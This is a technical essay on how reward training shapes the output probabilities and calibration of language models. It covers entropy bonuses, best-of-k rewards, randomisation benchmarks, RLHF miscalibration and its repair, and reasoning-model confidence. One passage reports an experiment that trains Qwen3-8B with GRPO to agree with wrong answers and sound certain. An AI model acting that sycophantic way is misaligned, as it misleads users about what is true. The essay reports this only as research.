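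### What training leaves behind

The simplest explanation for the remaining randomness is that training stopped before the probability reached 1. In the earlier model of training, where each answer has its own logit and there is no penalty, the probability for a 51% clue starts at 0.51 and passes 0.7 after about 86 units of training time. For the 70% clue, it passes 0.7 after about 21 units if it starts at 0.10. In both cases, the probability would keep rising toward 1 if training continued.

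The 0.7 may also be left over from the reference model, either because the sampled answers all earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to train on, or because a KL penalty preserved the ratio between equally rewarded answers. In both cases, the probability is still a prediction of text, and it is as good a guide to the truth as the base model was.

Without a penalty, the objective scores the primes 23 and 29 equally, so a probability of 0.7 on 23 doesn't mean 23 is the better answer. Such splits tend not to last. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability on a single method of solving a problem while maintaining accuracy. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy on AIME 2026 problems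 eventually fell abruptly under all five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty.

They blame the fall on the loss of alternative methods. To counter this, they prompt the model with different methods during training and balance its progress on each, which raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points. They also prove that a penalty can't stop the policy from concentrating on one method when that method's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β, which fits the earlier formula for the best policy.

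### Exploration and the entropy bonus

If a policy always gives the same answer, training can't show whether another would get a higher reward. Reinforcement learning on text explores by sampling from the policy, so if the policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, about three in ten training samples will be B. Once training ends, sampling B no longer helps improve the policy, but the network still gives it a probability of 0.3.

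Thompson sampling, an exploration method that dates from 1933, does turn credences into action probabilities. Unlike ordinary reward training, it chooses each action with the probability that the action is the best one, given the evidence so far. If the same river question came up repeatedly, Thompson sampling would at first answer A 70% of the time.

Developers often encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus to the objective, which becomes expected reward + α · H(π). The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), as it would under a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. For a clue that is right with frequency p, the log-odds of the favoured answer are (2p − 1)/α. At α = 0.5, clues of 60%, 70% and 90% lead to probabilities of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.83, so the weaker clues look almost calibrated. This match depends on the choice of α, and at α = 0.1 the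 same clues lead to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. If the policy chooses answer A over answer B with probability 0.7, A's expected reward is higher than B's by 0.85α.

### Reinforcement learning as inference

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives such policies from an inference problem. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal. The probability of a "yes" is exp(reward), so rewards must be zero or less. We then assume that every step was optimal and infer which actions the agent took.

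The calculation runs backwards from the last step. For each action, it finds the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal. Multiplying by the action's prior probability and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the policy. Levine uses a uniform prior and shows that any other prior can be included in the reward instead. A KL penalty is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus with β log π_ref added to the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by a very large number gives ordinary reward maximisation.

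*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that when the "RL as inference" framework gives action A a probability of 0.7, this is generally not the chance that A is the best action, although the framework's vocabulary suggests it is. The two differ because the framework uses only the reward the agent expects and leaves out how unsure the agent is about it.

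They demonstrate this with a problem that has one unknown action. In a version with ten actions, one always gives a reward of 1, eight always give 0.999, and the unknown action gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The unknown action has a 50% chance of being the best, so Thompson sampling picks it half the time until its reward is known. But its expected reward is zero, so the policy from the inference framework, with α = 0.2, picks it only about once in 1,300 tries.

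O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the payoffs from the start. The lowest possible average regret here is 1.5, and Thompson sampling has 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the inference framework, keeps growing with the number of actions, even at the algorithm's best setting. O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning, which adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and prove that it eventually takes any action that might be optimal.

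They accept that the inference framework has produced algorithms that work well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. Their criticism of its performance matters less for a language model that no longer learns after release. But their point about meaning still applies, because the framework can assign a "posterior" of less than 0.001 to an action that has an even chance of being the best.

In the river questions, the uncertainty disappears when rewards are averaged over the possible outcomes. If we start from a uniform prior and condition on the answer being right, exact inference gives A a probability of 0.7. But Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that exact inference of this kind generally favours gambles. For random environments, Levine instead uses a variational approximation, which averages over the uncertain outcomes before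 exponentiating. On the river questions, this leaves only the expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, so the probability of A approaches 1 as α shrinks.

### Acting without memory

A policy may also need randomness because it can't tell two situations apart. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan gave an example in 1994 with two states that look identical to the agent. Suppose the states are rooms, each with a left and a right door. In the first room, the left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second room, while the right door gives −1 and leads back to the first. In the second room, the right door gives 1 and leads to the first room, while the left door gives −1 and leads back to the second. An agent with memory can alternate between the doors and get 1 at every step. An agent without memory that always goes left gets 1 at most once, then −1 at every step after that.

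If the agent goes left with probability p, its long-run average reward is −(2p − 1)². The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which gives an average reward of zero. If the penalty for the wrong door is 6 in the first room and 2 in the second, the best p becomes 0.7. This value is a compromise between the two rooms, and an agent that knew which room it was in would never use it.

A language model can usually read everything that has happened in its current conversation, but separate samples for the same prompt can't see one another. Eysenbach and Levine analyse a similar case. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.7 and in the right jar with probability 0.3, and a policy without memory looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie. If it looks left with probability π, the expected number of looks is

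0.7/π + 0.3/(1 − π)

A policy that always looks left may never find the cookie. If it looks left with probability π = 0.7, the search takes two looks on average. The lowest possible average is 1.92 looks, at π = 0.60, because the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the credences.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that an uncertain goal like this could help explain why people and many animals match probabilities, choosing an option about as often as it pays off. In one comparison they cite, students at Yale nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better option. The rats' strategy would earn more on the river questions.

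### Rewarding the best of several samples

Some recent training methods reward the best of k samples instead of their average, mainly to keep a policy's answers varied, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) explains. Suppose answer i is right with probability p_i and the policy gives it probability π_i. All k independent samples miss it with probability (1 − π_i)^k, so the chance that at least one sample is right is

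J = 1 − Σ p_i (1 − π_i)^k

For k = 1 this is the usual straight line, and the best policy puts everything on the likeliest answer. For larger k, extra probability on an answer brings smaller and smaller gains. At the optimum the gain must be the same for every answer in use, so p_i (1 − π_i)^(k−1) is equal for all of them. With only two answers, 1 − π_A is π_B, and the condition becomes

π_A/π_B = (p_A/p_B)^(1/(k−1))

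| Strength of clue | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Under the best-of-two reward (k = 2), the policy's probability equals the credence only when there are two answers. If three answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best probabilities at k = 2 are 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. At k = 3 they are 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18. The spread depends on both the credences and k, so a probability of 0.60 could come from a 60% clue at k = 2 or a 70% clue at k = 3.

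*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the best of k samples preserves the diversity of a model's output. Under the formula, a policy benefits from spreading probability across answers that might be wrong, but not from keeping several right answers. On the prime question, J is 1 − π(27)^k, where 27 is the wrong answer, so J doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability between 23 and 29.

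The hedging also depends on drawing the samples independently. On the river questions with k = 2, the best independent policy succeeds 79% of the time. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers policies that choose all k answers together. Such a policy could answer A once and B once, and so succeed every time without randomness.

### Opponents and uncertain rewards

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The guesser wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let the model be the other player and show heads with probability p. A guesser who knows p picks the likelier side, so the model's expected payoff is

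1 − 2 · max(p, 1 − p)

The model's average payoff is highest at p = 0.5, where it is zero. With p = 0.7 the model loses 0.4 per round on average, and with p = 1 it loses every round. Game theorists call a plan that chooses actions at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

Suppose instead that the model loses 3 when both coins show heads, 7 when both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If the model shows heads with probability p, it loses 3p on average when the guesser picks heads and 7(1 − p) when the guesser picks tails. These are equal at p = 0.7, where the model loses 2.1 on average whatever the guesser does. At any other p, the guesser can make it lose more. The optimal probability of 0.7 reflects the stakes, and the model need not be uncertain about anything except the guesser's next move.

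Such a mixture is worthwhile only against an opponent who adapts. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, expected reward is again a straight line in p, with its maximum at 0 or 1. If that fixed strategy is the opponent's own best mixture, the line is flat, and every value of p gives the same expected reward.

The opponent can also be imaginary. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising expected reward against an adversary who chooses the reward function from a certain set. For a single choice with α = 1, the set contains every function of the form r(a) − log q(a), where q is any distribution over the actions. In their example, one action has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 1. Always choosing the better action guarantees an expected reward of 2, while choosing it 73% of the time guarantees 2.31. In this setting, a probability of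 0.7 would correspond to a reward gap of 0.85. The randomness protects against a mistaken reward, and the amount of randomness depends on the set of possible mistakes.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the result to changes in the environment. After training policies to push an object to a goal, they put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained on reward alone always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus took many routes and often got around it. In both the theory and the experiments, this protection requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

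### Can models randomise when asked?

Reward training may make a model worse at producing randomness, even when a task calls for it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four further-trained versions of each. When the models were asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the chi-squared statistic measuring deviation from uniformity was roughly ten times larger or more for the trained versions than for the base models. Meta's own Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time.

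The number 7 was also the most common answer from the base models, so further training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised the temperature until each trained version had at least as much next-token entropy as the base model, but the trained versions' answers were still less uniform. When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the trained versions most often produced no repeats, while the base models and a true random generator most often produced three.

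The models played two games against an adversary that knew their next-move probabilities and chose the best immediate reply. One was rock-paper-scissors. In the other, the model hid in one of several places and the adversary searched one of them. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
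|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO and reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though none came close to ideal play. Most of the deterioration in the Tülu models happened before reinforcement learning, which changed the scores by about five points at most. Llama-Instruct's post-training combines supervised training, DPO and the selection of highly rated samples. The results therefore show the effect of post-training as a whole on randomness, but are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

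West and Potts had people compare four-line poems on four topics, written by three of the 70-billion-parameter models. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none, and for overall preference on one. People's preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If other raters have similar tastes, training on their preferences would favour predictable poems. The study was small, with only five poems per model on each topic.

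More recent models have the same difficulty. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to give a random digit without reasoning first, and read the probabilities of the first output token. OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the base model gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%. The 69% can't be a credence, because a request for a random digit has no right answer.

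They also asked Google's Gemini models to guard four servers against an attacker who learns which servers they tend to inspect. They told the models that each server should be equally likely to be inspected, which would hold the attacker's success rate to 75%. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who always chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

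*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of requests. Its 448 tasks include drawing from a named distribution, predicting the output of a random program and shuffling a list. A model passes a task if a lenient statistical test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. A real random generator passes all of them.

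Their comparison of three small models with the base versions is hard to interpret. They describe a slight improvement from instruction tuning, but the tuned Llama-3.2-1B passed 10% of code tasks and 4% of text tasks, while its base version passed 11% of the two combined. None of the three base models passed more than 18%, so an almost even spread over digits doesn't mean that a base model can sample from any distribution on request. Language can matter too. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared coin tosses in English and Chinese, and found that several models were nearly even in only one of the two.

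The models do seem to have learned what the distributions look like. When Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more converted it correctly into a random digit or a draw from a bell curve. When the models had to generate the random number themselves, they favoured certain numbers, and their outputs were biased again. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to write a random 16-character string first and base its choice on it. The randomness then comes from the string, and the final answer follows from it by a fixed rule. Even if such a model chose A in exactly 70% of its responses, the probability of the token "A" after the string would be close to 0 or 1 each time.

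## How far RLHF changed measured probabilities, and how much can be undone

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. These directly test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which requests for random numbers can't do. Calibration was worse after post-training, and researchers have since found similar effects in other models, though they disagree about which stage of training causes them. On multiple-choice questions, rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration, but it can't restore the original ranking of the answers if training has changed it.

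### Early measurements of RLHF models

The first measurements, from 2022 to 2024, were of models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers with how often those answers were right, using a subset of MMLU's four-option questions. The two generally matched in the pretrained model, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

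On a separate set of exams, the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 had equal average scores on multiple-choice questions. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. OpenAI named RLHF as the method but gave no details, so we can't tell from the plots which part of post-training caused the change.

*Predicting vs. Acting* measured how well RLHF models predict text they didn't generate, using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing evenly among ten tokens. The paper compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news stories and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions consistently had higher perplexity. This is unsurprising for web text, which RLHF doesn't train models to predict, but it was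 also true of the chat data.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, using ordinary next-token prediction. The RLHF versions still did worse. If RLHF had left the original forecasts intact and changed only how the model used them, this training should have closed the gap. The result suggests that recovering those forecasts isn't easy, though it doesn't rule out doing so by other means.

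On text it had generated itself, the RLHF model was much less uncertain than the base model, giving its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, it was about as uncertain as the base model, or slightly more so. A temperature high enough to restore the lost uncertainty on the model's own text would therefore make its predictions on human-written text too flat.

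Much of the models' confidence on their own text concerned wording. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. They suggest that such phrases serve as an outline, since a model can plan a long text more easily if it can predict what it will write later. They conclude that a network of fixed size must give up some ability to forecast other people's text to act well. The evidence fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. A probability of 0.9 within a stock phrase is a good forecast of the model's own next token, but it doesn't measure whether the sentence is true.

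Another test, the Shannon game, used only the order of the probabilities. A model's score is the number of wrong tokens it ranks above the right one. On LAMBADA, a set of passages in which the model must predict the last word, Llama 2 7B averaged 7.6 and its RLHF version 10.0. Llama 2 70B averaged 6.2 and its RLHF version 8.6. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so it can't improve these scores.

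### The dispute over mode collapse

The 2022 online post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher writing as janus, described a loss of variety in OpenAI's models. It compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time, and many tokens in the answer had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci's distribution was fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely. When janus changed an answer partway through, text-davinci-002 often returned to the same closing sentence.

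Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post, but added a correction after several sources said that text-davinci-002 had never gone through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, tested text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. The strong preference for 97 did not reappear. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the trained models. The reply argued that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks one.

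This argument is weak when β is small. On the river questions at β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty has an entropy of 0.05, down from 0.61 in the reference model. A commenter also objected that entropy per token can miss repetition on a larger scale, citing Paul Christiano's anecdote about an OpenAI model trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, though their wording could vary as much as before.

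The observations of text-davinci-002 still stand, but they are not evidence about RLHF. The reply shows that RLHF doesn't always cause this particular collapse, but it accepts both the GPT-4 plots and the low entropy of over-trained policies as evidence that RLHF has an effect. There is good evidence that training on rated text can reduce variety, with or without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples uses log loss, but the ratings have already filtered the text, so even a model that predicts the filtered text perfectly can have a much narrower distribution than the base model.

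### Which stage does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of LLaMA-7B on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU, following the model through instruction tuning and then PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with synthetic instructions and longer training. PPO did not make it significantly worse. However, they ran PPO with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and their tests showed that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. PPO might have had a larger effect if it had updated all the model's weights.

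The comparison of Mistral-7B versions described earlier showed the opposite pattern, with good calibration after supervised training and poor calibration after DPO. Both results can be correct, because the effect of supervised training depends on the examples and on how long the model trains on them.

In a more recent experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to cause miscalibration by using GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and sounding certain. After 750 steps with β = 0.1, the ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). Despite the title, the experiment found no clear collapse. Sahoo describes the starting model as pretrained in one place and instruction-tuned in another, so it may already have gone through post-training, in which case the result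 wouldn't show what a first round of reinforcement learning does.

The conversational format may cause some of the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The evidence for the answer is the same in both cases, so when a test changes both the format and the training, some of the difference may come from the format rather than from reward.

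### What a temperature can undo

Kadavath and colleagues also tested an RLHF model built on their base models. It looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

The formula for the best policy shows when a temperature is enough. Suppose training has raised every reference probability to a power γ and rescaled the results:

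π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ

When responses are otherwise equally good, typicality bias raises the probabilities in the reference distribution to a power γ and renormalizes them. Sampling at temperature T changes the power to γ/T, so setting T = γ restores the reference distribution exactly. With two possible responses and γ = 2.5, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.89, and sampling at a temperature of 2.5 brings it back to 0.7.

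A general reward changes the probabilities differently. After training with a KL penalty and sampling at temperature T, the log-odds of A against B are

[log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r_A − r_B)/β] / T

This equals the reference log-odds only if

(r_A − r_B)/β = (T − 1) · log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))

A single temperature can therefore restore the reference probabilities on every question only if the reward margin is always proportional to the reference log-odds. This is nearly true for the river questions, because the margin and the log-odds both grow with the strength of the clue. The table uses β = 0.1 and the temperature that exactly corrects the probability for the 70% clue.

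| Strength of clue | Best policy's probability | After a temperature of 5.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.560 | 0.510 |
| 60% | 0.917 | 0.604 |
| 70% | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 0.99996 | 0.856 |

Only the 90% clue ends up noticeably wrong. This could explain why a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues, if their reward also tended to favour answers that already had a high probability under the base model.

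The method fails when the reward depends on something else. Suppose the reference model gives A a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 on two questions, but differences in style make the reward 0.3 higher for A on the first and 0.1 higher for B on the second. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.979 on the first question and 0.462 on the second. A temperature of 4.5 would return the first to about 0.7, but no temperature can raise the second above 0.5, because A is no longer the more likely answer.

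Sahoo used matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that can change the order of the answers. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the four options by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. Fitted on 200 marked questions, it reduced the sycophantic model's ECE on another 800 from 0.107 to 0.042. It also raised the accuracy of all three models by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Sahoo interprets the remaining error as a lasting effect of the reward, because a model with ordinary supervised training ended lower, at 0.037. But the starting model ended higher, at 0.060, so the remaining error is weak evidence of lasting damage.

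Temperature is also less useful for writing than for choosing among lettered options. When janus raised text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the output turned into nonsense before it moved away from the usual answer. In an extreme case, if one token has a probability of 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, a temperature of 2 reduces the favoured token to 4% and gives the other 96% to the rest, most of which would make no sense. Choosing among four options avoids this problem because there are no nonsensical tokens to boost. Changing the temperature at each token also differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step.

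Recalibrated confidence scores may have a low ECE and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used a response's average token entropy to estimate whether its answer was right, on 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a score to the chance of success, reduced the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. But the original score ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time, and the curve couldn't improve that ranking. The Brier score after scaling was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

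### Supervised training as a repair

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained four models further on multiple-choice questions after preference training. Three had gone through DPO, and they describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model. Their basic method applies log loss to the letter of the right answer, which again scores the model's probabilities as forecasts. They trained on 3,000 questions from three tests, then measured calibration on 2,000 new questions from the same tests and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training. The table gives the ECE for each model's top answer.

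| Model | Same tests: original | Same tests: temperature | Same tests: fine-tuning | ARC: original | ARC: temperature | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

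Fine-tuning gave the lowest calibration error on the familiar tests for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, adjusting the temperature did as well or better for the first two models, but removed little of the error for the other two. When Xiao and colleagues measured the calibration of all four options instead of only the top answer, adjusting the temperature beat fine-tuning on the familiar tests for every model.

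Fine-tuning did not undo the preference training. The models' scores in comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed about the same, and their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose slightly.

Xiao and colleagues chose models for their poor calibration, and avoided Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) selects models on the same basis. The original errors of 0.14 to 0.20 therefore shouldn't count as typical of preference-trained models.

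A stronger version of the method also trained on the text of the questions. It raised the Tülu model's accuracy on the familiar tests from 62% to 83%, but left an ECE of 0.09. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. The definition of ECE for top answers implies no such limit, since a model that is right 83% of the time could give every top answer a confidence of 0.83. If there is a threshold, it must come from what training can achieve, and Xiao and colleagues leave its value as an open question.

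In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested whether supervised training could repair calibration after reinforcement learning. They first measured five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For open questions, the model answered and then judged its own answer, and they used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.111 for GLM-4 9B to 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B. These figures may not apply to the leading commercial models of 2026, which are much larger.

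They then took Qwen3-4B, whose developers had used GRPO as the last stage of training, and trained it for another 1,600 steps in three ways on the same data. The AUC in the table is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| More GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
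| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUC, although Xie and colleagues write in the abstract that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy, since an overconfident model looks better calibrated when it is right more often. The experiment is good evidence that supervised training can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that additional reinforcement learning makes calibration worse.

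Supervised training gave the model a much wider range of confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, so 6% of the questions had a confidence between those values. After supervised training, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%.

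For maths and trivia, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. Training on the original GSM8K solutions instead lowered its accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%. The training data covered all seven test tasks and the self-judgement prompts, so the results don't show how well the repair works on unfamiliar tasks. On open questions, the repaired number comes from the model's separate judgement of its answer, so the probability of the answer's own tokens may not have become a better forecast.

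### Using the base model as a reference

These repairs all need marked answers. If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can serve as the reference instead. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model's confidence on unmarked questions to correct a post-trained model. *SupportCal* (2026) fits a single temperature against the base model and uses pretrained models to weight each question. On the river questions, if the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the trained model gives it 0.992, a temperature of 5.72 makes them agree, and we can calculate it without knowing which river is longer.

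Tan and colleagues propose two other methods. The first runs the base model on the trained model's answer and uses the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. The second trains a small projection that converts the trained model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer, which avoids running both models.

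All of these methods rely on the base model's uncertainty, which may no longer be appropriate after further training. If that training taught the model facts from a gazetteer, it might answer 95% of the river questions correctly, and matching its confidence to the base model's 0.7 would make it underconfident. Even if the base model is well calibrated on its own answers, the probabilities it assigns to another model's answers may not be calibrated.

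*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that taking confidence from the base model worked poorly for reasoning models. In tests of five Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, self-consistency, which measures how often repeated samples agree, did better for every model and every set, whether or not the base model was given the reasoning. The base model might not be able to produce the answer itself if it has to score it without the reasoning, while including the reasoning may already make the answer obvious, even if the reasoning is wrong.

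## Reasoning models: why the answer token is nearly certain

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and by then it has usually stated its conclusion. The answer token therefore gets a probability close to 1, whether the conclusion is right or wrong. This happens in any model that reasons first, with or without reinforcement learning. RLVR separately makes the lines of reasoning more alike, so repeated samples also give the same answer more often.

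### A sum over chains of reasoning

Let z be a chain of reasoning, meaning everything the model writes before its answer. The probability that a response to question x ends in answer a is

P(a | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. The answer frequency estimates the left side. The answer-token probability is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model happened to write.

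Suppose a model is asked which of two rivers, A or B, is longer, and it has ten equally likely chains of thought. Seven conclude that A is longer and three that B is, and after each chain the model states that chain's conclusion with probability 0.99. The total probability of A is then 0.7 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01 = 0.696, so A will be the answer in about 70% of a large sample of responses. In any single response, however, the answer token will almost always have probability 0.99, whether it is A or B.

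If A is right on 70% of such questions, the model's frequency of answering A, also 70%, is well calibrated. Single responses are right only 58% of the time, so their answer-token probabilities, which are close to 1, have an ECE of about 0.4. Raising the temperature of the answer token could lower every confidence to 0.58, but A and B would then get the same confidence, although A is right 70% of the time and B only 30%.

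The answer's entropy is 0.614 before the model starts to reason and 0.056 once a reasoning chain is complete. The difference of 0.558, or 91% of the initial entropy, comes from uncertainty about which chain the model will write.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the answer before any reasoning exists, which researchers often estimate by sampling, from uncertainty about whether an answer is right given one particular chain of reasoning. Given that chain, a good estimate of the probability that the answer is right could well be higher than 0.7, since the chain might contain a valid proof. The answer-token probability of 0.99 is an accurate forecast of the model's own next token, but it does not estimate either kind of uncertainty.

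The probability that the response will end in A starts near 0.7 and gradually moves towards 0.99 or 0.01 as the chain comes to support or reject A. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities was poorly calibrated at the first step of the reasoning and became worse at later steps. It calls this counterintuitive, because a model might be expected to have more information as it nears the answer. The sum over chains offers an explanation, since the model's next tokens can become more predictable without its conclusion becoming more likely to be right.

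### Swapping the reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested what the answer token depends on in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 responses to each multiple-choice question from CommonsenseQA and to each prompt in a set that the models had to classify as safe or unsafe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave the answer token a probability above 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues call these base models, but they had apparently already gone through post-training, since their names lack the suffix that Qwen gives its pretrained-only versions.

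When the reasoning in a response was replaced with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer, the models switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Reasoning about another question gave the models no good grounds for certainty, so this is strong evidence that the answer token repeats the conclusion of the preceding text.

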